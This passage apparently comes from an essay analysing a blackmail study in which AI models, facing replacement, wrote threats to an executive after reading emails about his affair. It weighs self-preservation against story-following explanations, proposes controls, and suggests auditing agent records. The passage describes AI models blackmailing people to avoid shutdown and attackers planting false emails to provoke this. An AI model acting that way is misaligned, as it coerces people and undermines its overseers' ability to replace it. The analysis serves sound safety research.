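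The complaint about anecdotes applies only partly to the blackmail study, which had repeated runs, many models and comparison conditions, but the complaint about interpretation applies more fully. "The model blackmailed the executive to preserve itself" includes a motive, while the runs show only that the model wrote a threat after reading certain emails. It might have been pursuing its assigned goal, acting to avoid replacement, or continuing a story in which an affair and a deadline make blackmail the obvious next event. To separate these explanations, researchers could bury the affair among hundreds of routine emails, or add a harmless way to postpone the shutdown. If the blackmail rate stayed high when the affair was buried and fell when the model had the harmless option, the story explanation would look weaker.

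A model's motive for sending a blackmail message matters less to the person who receives it, because the threat is real even if the model sent it because the situation resembled a thriller. But the motive does affect predictions about other situations. A model that follows dramatic cues should be harmless when they are absent, while one that resists replacement might find other methods.

### Possible harms and contrived tests

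The usual reply to such criticism, and Anthropic's reason for running the tests, is that developers should look for a serious harm before it becomes common. If they wait until they can measure how often it occurs in deployment, people will already have been harmed. Even a single case gives developers something to study and fix. Early attention also matters more as companies give AI systems more access and less supervision.

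This reply justifies further investigation, but it does not show how much priority blackmail should have over other risks. A determined search can find an input that produces almost any bad behaviour, so the priority depends on how severe the harm is and how much of the scenario has to be in place before it occurs. For example, a behaviour that persists when researchers remove half the contrived details deserves more concern than one that disappears when they change a name.

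The opposite error is to dismiss a result because its scenario was contrived. The contrivance suggests that $P(s)$ is small for that exact scenario, but not that $r(s)$ is low in less contrived situations, which the experiment did not sample. The individual elements of the blackmail scenario are not strange, since companies give AI systems access to email, replace old software and employ people with secrets. An attacker could also set up the rest, for instance by sending a company's AI system false emails.

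A company that runs AI agents could also estimate how often situations like the one in the blackmail study arise. It could search a random sample of the agents' records for situations in which an agent learned both that someone planned to replace it and that it had a way to stop them. It could then replay those situations with small variations and count the threats.
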